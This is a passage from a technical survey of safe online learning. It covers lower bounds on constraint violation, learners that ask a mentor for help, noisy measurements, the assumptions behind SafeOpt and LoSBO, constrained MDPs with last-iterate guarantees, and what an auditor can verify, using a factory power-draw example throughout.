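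If there is no limit on how fast the constraint can change, no method can guarantee safety. Suppose the grid operator may demand a draw of at most 40 kilowatts during a shortage or at least 60 during a surplus of solar power. It announces its demand only after the controller has chosen. Each demand is easy to meet, but no draw meets both. If the operator decides by tossing a coin, the controller breaks the constraint with a probability of at least one half in every hour. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the controller cannot observe anything beforehand that predicts the toss.

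If some action is safe under every possible constraint, the learner can always play it, but it may perform very poorly. When the allowance could fall from 50 to 10 kilowatts in any hour, a controller that guarantees safety in every hour must never draw more than 10. If the allowance then stays at 50 all year, the controller has left 40 kilowatts unused in every hour, and its regret grows linearly.

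### Asking for help when errors are irreversible

When errors are irreversible, a learner cannot safely test whether an action is disastrous by trying it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can instead ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. In each round, the learner observes a situation, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts alone or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, which the learner never observes, is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$, given that no catastrophe has happened so far.

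Multiplying the payoffs over all rounds gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. Low average risk isn't enough, because a risk of one in 10,000 per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, and the number of questions to be sublinear in $T$ so that the learner gradually becomes independent.

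The learner has to use the mentor's past answers to decide what to do in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If the learner is in situation $x$ and copies the mentor's action for $x'$, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most $L\|x-x'\|$.

They prove that this assumption is not enough. For any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is almost certain even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof represents situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides this range into many small sections. The correct action in each section is unrelated to those in neighbouring sections, so the learner can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

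For example, with a million rounds, 1,000 questions, about 32,000 sections and $L = 1$, the learner has answers for at most 3 per cent of the sections and chooses wrongly in about half of the remaining rounds. Each wrong choice has an average risk of only about 8 in a million, but there are about 484,000 of them, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the mentor.

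The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. In one version, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn against an adversary. In another, a weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the situations are random and not too concentrated. The learner runs a standard algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random times, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the learner is about to take, which limits the risk of each mistake.

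If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. With $n = 1$ and a million rounds, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of about one in 10,000, for a total regret of 0.01. It asks about 100,000 questions, or one in every ten rounds. With $n = 10$, regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks questions in 72 per cent of the rounds. The theorem therefore has little practical use unless a few numbers can describe each situation. Its guarantee also depends on the mentor's safety, since a learner that closely follows a dangerous mentor has low regret.

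In this model, Plaut and colleagues judge the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so the learner is not penalized for getting itself into worse ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove this limitation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their learner also has to earn a high reward, its actions affect later situations, and nobody resets it after an error. They compare it with a mentor who starts from the same situation but then goes through a separate sequence of situations, so a learner that ruins its chances of later reward has high regret.

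Without a mentor, no learner could succeed in this setting, because one of two untried actions might lead to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner could not tell in advance which was which. With a mentor, a learner can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 theorem. The regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ up to other factors. This is $T^{3/4}$ for $n = 1$ but $T^{21/22}$, which is almost linear, for $n = 10$.

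## What happens when the assumptions fail

Each bound above depends on assumptions about the readings, the constraint function or the available actions. If an assumption fails, the result can be a slightly worse rate, a weaker measure of safety or no guarantee.

### When a noisy constraint looks like a changing one

The algorithms that limit hard violation need exact constraint values. Aggarwal proved that when measurements of these values are noisy, no learner can keep both regret and hard violation sublinear in every case. The proof compares two situations that produce the same measurements but require different actions.

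Suppose the factory's meter shows how far the draw $x_t$ was above or below the allowance, and each extra kilowatt drawn lowers the loss by one unit. In situation A, the allowance is always 50 kilowatts, but the meter reads 10 kilowatts too high or too low with equal probability. In situation B, the meter is exact, but the allowance is 40 or 60 kilowatts with equal probability. In both situations, the reading is $x_t - 50$ plus or minus 10 with equal probability, so the controller behaves the same way in A and B, however long it runs.

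A draw of 50 kilowatts is ideal in A, but in B it exceeds the allowance by 10 kilowatts in half of all hours. A draw of 40 kilowatts is always safe in B but has a regret of 10 units per hour in A. The best compromise is about 46.7 kilowatts, which gives a regret of 3.3 units per hour in A and an average hard violation of 3.3 kilowatt-hours per hour in B. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the regret totals 29,200 units and the violation totals 29,200 kilowatt-hours.

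For the general result, let actions range from 0 to 1, with loss $-x$ and a limit of 1/2 in situation A. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\theta = \min(\sigma, 1/2)$ the size of the random shift. Write $y_t = x_t - 1/2$. The regret in A is then $-\sum_t y_t$, and the expected hard violation in one round of B is

$$V(y_t) = \tfrac12\big([y_t-\theta]_+ + [y_t+\theta]_+\big).$$

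For every $y$, the sum $-y + 2V(y)$ equals the larger of $\theta$ and $|y|$, so it is at least $\theta$. Since the actions have the same distribution in both situations, adding up all the rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}_A[\mathrm{Regret}_T] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_B[V^{\mathrm{hard}}_T] \;\ge\; \theta T .$$

At least one of the two expectations must therefore be $\theta T/3$ or more, which is at least $\min(\sigma,1)\,T/6$.

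This argument works only if the learner doesn't know how the noise is distributed. A controller that knew its meter was exact could rule out situation A. Aggarwal therefore proved a second lower bound for Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation, where the larger of regret and hard violation is at least of order

$$\min(\sigma,1)\;T\left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2 .$$

The safe draw depends on the lowest allowance that can occur, but the readings mostly provide information about averages. Two distributions of the allowance can share a mean, a variance and many other averages but have different lowest values. Gaussian noise blurs this difference, so the learner needs an enormous number of readings to detect it. The result allows some sublinear rates, but regret and hard violation can't both be of order $T^{0.99}$, for example.

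To distinguish situations A and B, an auditor would need information that is not in the controller's own log, such as readings from a second meter whose errors are independent of the first meter's. The two meters would always agree in B and would disagree about half the time in A.

### Budget violation with noisy readings

Noise distorts the measured violation much less when positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose the factory draws exactly its allowance every hour, and the meter has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours. If we subtract the allowance from each reading and add up the differences over a year, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 940 kilowatt-hours. If we clip each difference at zero before adding, the noise contributes an average of 4 kilowatt-hours every hour, so the apparent hard violation for the year is about 35,000 kilowatt-hours.

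Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, therefore adds signed readings to a running balance, which it resets to zero whenever the balance goes negative. As in Yu and colleagues' algorithm for random constraints, the weight on the constraint grows exponentially with the balance, and LEDGER subtracts a small amount from the balance each round. To deal with the noise, LEDGER also cuts off extreme readings so that a single error cannot dominate the balance, and sets the weight to zero when the balance is zero so that frequent resets add little to the bound.

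LEDGER has expected regret of order $\sqrt T$ and expected budget violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. It requires common feasibility but not Slater's condition. The measurement errors may vary in size and depend on one another, but they must average zero given everything that came before, and the designer must know a bound on their variance. A meter that reads one kilowatt-hour too low every hour violates the zero-average condition, and the controller would treat a budget overspent by 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year as balanced.

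The logarithm in the budget violation is unavoidable for learners with regret of order $\sqrt T$. Aggarwal proved this with two fixed constraints on actions between 0 and 1: $\rho(x-1) \le 0$, which makes every action safe, and $\rho x \le 0$, which allows only zero. At any action, the noisy readings of the two constraints differ on average by $\rho$, and the average of $T$ readings has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt T$. If the first constraint is the true one, a learner that wrongly plays zero has a regret of 1 per round, so the probability of this mistake can't be much above $1/\sqrt T$. The learner can be that certain only if $\rho$ exceeds the standard error by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. When $\rho$ is slightly smaller, the learner has to keep playing actions near 1 even if the second constraint is true, and it exceeds the budget by about $\rho T$, which is of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log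 T}$.

The constants in LEDGER's bound are large. At the factory, with draws from 0 to 100 kilowatts, slopes of at most 1 and meter noise of 10 kilowatt-hours, the theorem limits the expected budget violation after one year to about 871,000 kilowatt-hours, while the largest possible violation is 876,000. After ten years, the bound is about a third of the largest possible violation for that period.

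### Why safe bandits can tolerate noise

The safe bandits described earlier also receive noisy readings, but they stay safe in every round with high probability. This is partly because their constraint is fixed, so the noise averages out over repeated readings. In situation B, averaging gives only the mean allowance of 50 kilowatts, and drawing that much power is not safe.

However, a fixed constraint is not enough to prevent budget violations. Aggarwal points out that the constraints $\rho(x-1)$ and $\rho x$ are also fixed, and that zero is safe under both. Any learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ still violates the budget by order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$ in the worst case. The safe bandits avoid this because they start from an action with a known positive margin, which zero does not have under $\rho x \le 0$.

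### A guess in place of a proven multiplier

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a confidence multiplier $\beta_t$, which combines an upper limit $B$ on the unknown function's norm with a term for the measurement noise. Several of the implementations that Fiedler and colleagues surveyed replaced this formula with a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

Fiedler and colleagues tested whether confidence bounds with $\beta_t = 2$ contained the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. On average, the function fell outside the bounds at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, although the rate varied widely between functions.

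A bound may fail in a region that SafeOpt never visits, so a failed bound does not always lead to an unsafe action. Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that every function had safe and unsafe regions, and started each run from a safe setting. They calculated the Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10 per cent. With $\beta_t = 2$, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function.

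| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that failed to start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_t = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
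| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Performance is the function's value at the setting that looked best at the end of the run, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0 per cent and the maximum is 100 per cent.

The figure of 2,862 is for the worst of 100 functions, and the average failure rate was much lower, at 3.95 per cent. The worst case still matters because SafeOpt's theorem applies to each function separately, and a factory has only one transformer. In the second row, a norm limit of 2.5 met the target of at most 1 per cent unsafe runs on average, but on the worst function it led to 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000.

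### Repairs, and what they still assume

The first repair is to compute the multiplier with a valid formula. Earlier formulas were so cautious that they could prevent exploration altogether, which may explain why programmers resorted to guesses. Fiedler and colleagues used a tighter one:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I + \tfrac1\lambda K_t\big)\Big)} .$$

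Here $R$ is the noise level, $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the model, $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability, and $K_t$ is a matrix of the similarities between the tried settings. A computer can evaluate all of this except $B$ from the data. With the correct limit of 10, no run was unsafe.

Fiedler and colleagues knew $B$ only because they had generated the functions themselves. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper limit from ordinary knowledge of a machine. Measurements don't provide one either, because finite data generally give only an underestimate, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains. The usual reconstruction from exact data is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the points. The true function may have a larger norm,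 for example because it dips narrowly between two of the points.

If $B$ is set very high for safety, the algorithm may never start exploring. This happened in more than two thirds of the runs with a limit of 20, twice the true norm. The model of similarity also has to be right. In another experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, the norm limit was correct, but the model assumed that the function stayed similar over distances four times too long, and unsafe runs occurred again. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also finds that safety depends heavily on such settings and that it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

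The second repair removes the norm from the safety check. Fiedler and colleagues call their method Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the function and a limit $E$ on the size of any measurement error. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,\|x - x'\| \ge h ,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and the function can fall by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|$ on the way to $x'$. If the reading is 0.9, the error limit 0.1, the Lipschitz constant 2 and the threshold 0, all settings within a distance of 0.4 are safe. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The statistical model still decides which certified setting to try next, so a poor choice of $\beta_t$ can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

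LoSBO's guarantee requires bounded noise, which excludes Gaussian noise. If an engineer set $E$ to three standard deviations of Gaussian noise, one or two of every thousand readings would be too high by more than $E$, and each could lead LoSBO to certify an unsafe setting. LoSBO also has no proven guarantee that it will explore well, although it had the best final performance in the comparison.

The Lipschitz constant is a harder problem. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues could calculate it from the true function, which a real user cannot do. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that both the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown. Estimating the constant by experiment is circular, because choosing safe trials already requires knowing it. The estimate is also likely to be too low if the function is steepest in the unsafe region. In *Safe exploration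 in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by $a$ at every step. The state shrinks towards zero at $a = 0.9999$ and grows exponentially at $a = 1.0001$, so a tiny change in $a$ has a very large effect where the system becomes unsafe.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply that a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that practitioners must judge this case by case. An engineer might be able to calculate the transformer's largest possible temperature rise per kilowatt from its design. No comparable calculation is known for the norm.

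The third repair estimates the missing norm from data. The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to the noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. With 1,000 random functions and the settings in their experiments, it may discard almost 80. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise $B$.

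Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions. It was too low for two of them, or 1 per cent, where their theorem allowed a failure rate of 10 per cent. They also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe. The safety theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It allows a further 1 per cent chance that the confidence bounds fail, so it guarantees a safe run with a probability of at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89 per cent. This guarantee holds only if the random functions are a representative sample, and the theorem allows another 1 per cent chance that they are not.

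The more serious limitation is the assumption that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that a machine's behaviour comes from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief. The 200 test functions were random combinations of the same building blocks as the random functions, which makes them a favourable test. The forerunner, PACSBO, relied instead on the assumption that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm, which an engineer also has no obvious way to check.

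The problem remains in more recent work. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different types of noise but treats the norm as known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known limit on the norm of the difference between a prior model and the true system.

### Losses and constraints that are not convex

If the slope of a convex constraint is zero at an unsafe action, no other action violates the constraint less, so no safe action exists. Without convexity, the learner can get stuck at an unsafe action where the slope is zero, even though a safe action exists.

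Suppose a fan at the factory vibrates too strongly at most speeds. The constraint value has a shallow local minimum of $+1$ at a draw of 60 kilowatts, rises on both sides and falls below zero only for draws under 30. A gradient method multiplies the penalty weight by the slope, which is zero at 60, so the product is zero however large the weight becomes. If the loss is flat there too, the controller stays at 60 kilowatts and its hard violation grows by 1 every hour.

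Sinha and Vaze tried their algorithm with the exponential penalty on a problem of this type, although their theorem requires convexity. They used a public dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network with 30 inputs and ten hidden nodes estimated the probability $\hat y_t$ that each transaction was fraudulent before the true label was revealed. For a legitimate transaction, the loss was $-\log(1-\hat y_t)$ and the constraint value was zero. For a fraudulent one, the loss was zero and the constraint value was $-\log \hat y_t$, which is small when $\hat y_t$ is close to 1.

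The network started from random weights and saw each transaction once. Sinha and Vaze varied the strength of the exponential penalty to plot how many frauds the network caught at different false-alarm rates. The area under this curve was about 0.92, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection. The hard violation grew more and more slowly in the run for which they plotted it, as the theorem would require.

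The result is encouraging for fraud detection, but the violation curve is weak evidence about the guarantee. Only the 492 frauds could add to the violation. If the functions had been convex and the other assumptions had held, each fraud could have added at most $GD$, for a total of at most $492\,GD$. The theorem's bound for 284,807 rounds is about $29{,}800\,GD$, roughly sixty times that total, so no outcome could have exceeded it.

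The size of the violation is also hard to interpret. The plotted curve ends at roughly 350. A network that gave every transaction a 50 per cent probability of fraud would have ended at 341, because each fraud would have added $\log 2$. That network would be useless for detecting fraud, so we cannot conclude from the total alone that the constraint made the learner safe.

Common feasibility is also doubtful here. Sinha and Vaze argue that it holds because networks with more parameters than they need can fit their data perfectly, but this network has only about 320 adjustable weights for 284,807 transactions. Its output also stays below 1 for any finite weights, so every fraud counts as at least a small violation.

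The experiment shows that the algorithm can train a neural network with little computation per update, because each update needs only the current values and gradients. It can't show whether the constraint violation would also level off for a much larger network. A larger network might fit the frauds more closely, but it could also get stuck or change its behaviour on one type of transaction while learning about another. The experiment also replayed a fixed recording of transactions once, so it didn't test the algorithm against fraudsters who react to the network's decisions, as real ones could. The theorem for convex functions would cover such an adversary.

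### When no action satisfies every constraint

Without common feasibility, the usual definition of regret has no comparator, and even the best fixed action may have a large violation. Sinha and Vaze show that budget violation can still be bounded if the learner only needs to satisfy the constraints, not minimize losses.

Their bound depends on how close the constraints come to being compatible. Let $F$ be the largest absolute constraint value. For each fixed action, find its budget violation over the run. The smallest of these, divided by $F$, is

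$$P_T = \frac1F\,\min_x\,\max_{I}\,\sum_{t\in I} g_t(x),$$

where $I$ ranges over all runs of consecutive rounds. The learner does not need to know $P_T$. It keeps an ordinary virtual queue, multiplies the latest constraint function by the current balance and passes the result to AdaGrad. Its budget violation is at most of order

$$P_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt T .$$

The exponents come from dividing the run into blocks of $S$ rounds. Within a block, the balance changes by at most $FS$, so the proof can treat it as almost constant. The best fixed action overspends by at most $P_T F$ in each of the $T/S$ blocks. Leaving out constants and assuming $S \ge P_T$, the largest balance $Q$ then satisfies

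$$Q^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt T\,Q + ST + \frac{P_T T}{S}\,Q ,$$

which limits $Q$ to order $\sqrt T + \sqrt{ST} + P_T T/S$. The last two terms are equal when $S = P_T^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, and both are then $P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the algorithm does not have to choose $S$.

Suppose the grid operator normally limits the factory to 40 kilowatts but requires it to draw at least 60 for 20 hours in a row. A constant draw of 40 kilowatts falls 20 short in each of those hours, so it violates the budget by 400 kilowatt-hours. With draws between 0 and 100, $F$ is 60, so $P_T$ is about 6.7. Over a year, the first term of the bound is about 800, compared with 94 for $\sqrt T$. Multiplying the first term by $F$ and ignoring the other constants gives about 48,000 kilowatt-hours. The learner's guarantee is far weaker than what the best fixed draw achieves.

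If the operator instead chooses between the two demands by an hourly coin toss, as in the earlier example, $P_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, so the theorem no longer usefully limits the average violation. Even for small $P_T$, it does not limit hard violation, because the virtual queue allows savings to offset later excesses. It also gives no guarantee about how well the factory does its work, since the problem has no losses.

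### Which assumptions an auditor can verify

An auditor can check several assumptions by reading the code:

- The set of allowed actions is convex and bounded. The projection step defines this set, and its diameter $D$ follows from it.
- The deployed update rule matches the one in the theorem, including the step sizes, the penalty and the treatment of the horizon. A fixed multiplier of 2 in place of a valid formula would be visible here.
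- The losses and constraints are convex, if the code contains their formulas. The constraint $x - b_t$ is convex for every allowance $b_t$, while a loss that depends on the weights of a neural network with hidden nodes generally is not.

Other assumptions require data. For most of these, data can reveal a failure but cannot prove that the assumption will continue to hold:

- Common feasibility and Slater's condition. If the log contains the full constraint functions, the auditor can calculate whether one action satisfied all of them, and with what margin. The result applies only to past rounds.
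- Meter errors that average zero and have a known variance. The auditor can compare the meter with a more accurate instrument. The learner's readings alone may not be enough, as situations A and B show.
- A safe starting action. Earlier operation or a supervised test can provide evidence, preferably with the margin that safe bandits need.
- The Lipschitz constant, and the limit $\nu$ on how much a constraint can change between rounds. One pair of accurate measurements can show that a stated value is too low. No finite number of measurements can show that it is high enough, so a positive case has to come from physics or engineering.

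For some assumptions, neither the code nor any amount of data is enough:

- The upper limit on the norm of an unknown function, which finite data can only bound from below.
- The assumption that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of simulated functions. The auditor has only one true function.
- The claim that future constraints will remain compatible, or will keep changing slowly, when nothing outside the records restricts them.

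*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that without structural assumptions about an unknown system, no policy can be certified as safe. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove the need for such assumptions, and an auditor can only choose which ones to accept. An engineer can defend a limit on temperature rise per kilowatt more easily than a limit on a norm.

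## What a bound says about the policy in use today

Suppose the factory's controller alternates each day between policy A, which exceeds a daily limit by one unit, and policy B, which stays one unit below it. The excesses and savings cancel over any even number of days, so the terminal violation is zero. But an auditor who arrives on one of policy A's days will find an unsafe policy in use, and the controller will keep using it every second day for as long as it runs.

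### A safe average of unsafe policies

This problem is common in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually model safety with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP, each action also affects the situation, or state, that the learner faces next. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode stays within a limit. At the factory, an episode could be a day, the state could be the transformer's temperature and the amount of waiting work, and the cost could be wear on the transformer.

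Primal-dual methods for CMDPs put a price on the cost and raise it after a violation, like the methods for long-term constraints. Their classical guarantee covers a mixture policy, which draws one of the $T$ past policies at random and follows it for the episode. As *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) spells out, the expected cost of the mixture is the average of the past policies' expected costs:

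$$V_c^{\bar\pi} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_c^{\pi_t}.$$

An equal mixture of A and B is therefore exactly at the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the constraint then holds only on average over the random draw, and the policy drawn may violate it badly. A mixture also requires storing every past policy. Engineers normally use the final policy, which the classical theorem does not cover.

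The final policy can be unsafe, as a small example shows. Suppose policy A earns 0.9 more reward per day than policy B, but A's daily cost is one unit above the limit and B's is one unit below it. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, A is the better choice while $2\lambda$ is below 0.9. The penalty starts at zero, rises by 0.1 for each unit above the limit, and falls by 0.1 for each unit below it. The controller runs A for five days, until the penalty reaches 0.5. It then runs B for a day, which lowers the penalty to 0.4 and makes A the better choice again. From then on it alternates between the two policies forever, so a run can end on A, which exceeds the limit.

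### Preventing the cancellation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compared two ways of learning in an unknown CMDP. One solves a linear program in every episode and has a hard violation of order $\sqrt K$ after $K$ episodes. Hard violation, called "strong" violation in the CMDP literature, adds up the policy's expected excess over the limit in each episode. But the programs are large. With 100 states, 10 actions and 24 steps, the smaller version has on the order of 24,000 variables and the larger one 2.4 million.

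The other way is to adjust a penalty on constraint violations, which takes much less computation. For these methods, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed total of violations, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They left open whether such a method could have a bound without this cancellation.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Over $K$ episodes, their method has regret and hard violation of order $\sqrt K$, even when regret is counted so that episodes with unusually high reward cannot offset poor ones. It adds a penalty based on the square of the violation, which damps the oscillation. But the designer must supply a policy known to be strictly safe and a lower bound on its safety margin. The learner repeats this policy until it knows the CMDP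 well enough, and halving the margin can make that phase four times as long.

A year later, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, dropped the known safe policy and used regularization, which adds terms that discourage abrupt changes. For a single constraint with limit $\alpha$, the policy maximizes and the price minimizes

$$V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \alpha) + \tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

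The entropy term $\mathcal H(\pi)$, which measures how random the policy is, makes the policy shift gradually when the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. The term $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ limits how large $\lambda$ grows.

With $\tau = 0.1$, the controller in the example no longer jumps between A and B. If it computes the best regularized policy every day, it settles within about a week on choosing A with a probability of 52 per cent. The expected cost then stays about 0.045 above the limit. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this excess but also requires smaller price steps, or the oscillation returns. This is one reason the proven rates are slow.

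The auditor can now evaluate one fixed rule, but the controller still exceeds the limit on about half of all days. As Efroni and colleagues note, the best safe policy in a CMDP may have to randomize its actions, because the constraint applies to an expectation. Such a constraint is acceptable for wear that builds up over months. But if a breaker trips at any excess, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still stop production on about half of all days.

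Last-iterate convergence means that the policies themselves converge, not just their average. Müller and colleagues prove that when the learner can calculate each policy's value exactly, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of meeting the safety limit after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates. In an unknown CMDP, their algorithm's hard violation is of order $K^{0.93}$. A strictly safe policy must exist, and although the learner does not need to know it, the theorem's parameters depend on its safety margin.

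Another experiment compared both kinds of method on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary method kept violating the constraint, while the regularized one stabilized. Changing the learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. The ordinary method had better results when slack in some episodes could offset violations in others, so an auditor who compared only these signed totals would have preferred the less safe learner. The regularized method's success is weaker evidence for its theorem, because the plotted runs used parameters tuned by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

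### Faster rates and smaller violations

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced both regret and hard violation to order $\sqrt K$ without linear programs. Their penalty on violations is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the limit, and otherwise takes a single fixed value, high enough that no policy can gain from a violation. To set that value, the designer must know the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints. The bound implies that most of the policies used in a long run are nearly safe, but it does not guarantee that the last one is.

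*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin to the regularized method. The margin shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is slow enough to cover the learner's remaining errors after an initial period. The hard violation is then constant up to logarithmic factors, but the regret is of order $K^{5/6}$.

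That constant can be very large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial period whose length is of order $(H^3C_B)^3\log^{3/2}(H^3C_B)$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and the constant $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. Even with $H = 5$ and $C_B = 1$, this period lasts about 20 million episodes, ignoring the remaining constants.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that a policy's expected violation eventually becomes exactly zero, the kind of guarantee an auditor wants. But this theorem uses fixed parameters chosen for a target accuracy, while the theorem on total violation uses parameters that shrink over time, so an auditor would have to check which version is running. In their experiments, the method kept violations near zero, but they scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too cautious.

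Other work reaches a good final policy sooner. For a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in a given CMDP, Lu and colleagues reduce the number of policy-gradient evaluations to order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, or $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the learner solves a smaller problem accurately before each update of the Lagrange multiplier. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, Müller and colleagues' rate gives ten billion evaluations, and the new rates give about 3,200 and 100. When the learner also has to explore, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of episodes from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, or from 100 trillion to a million at the same accuracy. The analysis also covers large state spaces that a limited number of features can describe.

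These results assume that the CMDP stays the same. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) lets the average rewards and costs change between episodes and measures their total departure from fixed values by a number $C$. Regret and hard violation are then of order $\sqrt K + C$. If the departure averages 0.01 per episode over a million episodes, $C$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, so changes in the environment account for most of the bound.

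### How many bad rounds a total allows

If the hard violation is at most $V$, then at most $V/\varepsilon$ rounds can have an excess of $\varepsilon$ or more, because each such round adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total. A bound on terminal or budget violation does not limit the number of these rounds, because safe rounds can offset unsafe ones.

For the algorithm with the exponential penalty, the bound was about 60,800 after a million rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, up to 608,000 of those rounds may be bad. The table shows the same conversion for other bounds and omits constants for the CMDP methods.

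| Bound on hard violation | After a million rounds | Rounds that may exceed 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential penalty | 60,800 | 608,000 |
| Projection in two dimensions | 400 | 4,000 |
| CMDP methods of order $\sqrt K$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| CMDP method of order $K^{0.93}$ | 380,000 | all |

The last bound allows every episode to be bad until more than 100 trillion have run. Müller and colleagues correctly conclude that the share of bad episodes tends to zero, but no real system would run long enough to benefit from that guarantee.

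An auditor cannot tell which rounds are bad, even from a low count. If at most 4,000 of a million rounds are bad, a round drawn at random is bad with a probability of at most 0.4 per cent. This limit does not apply to today's round, because today's round is not drawn at random and the 4,000 bad rounds could be the most recent ones.

The more violation has already been logged, the less the bound allows in the remaining rounds. Suppose the bound for a million rounds is 60,800 and the log shows a hard violation of 60,000 after 900,000 rounds. If the theorem applies, the remaining 100,000 rounds can add at most 800. If the log shows no violation, the bound allows them to add up to 60,800. In this example a single round can add at most 1, so the bound restricts today's action only when less than 1 of it remains, and with no logged violation all of it remains.

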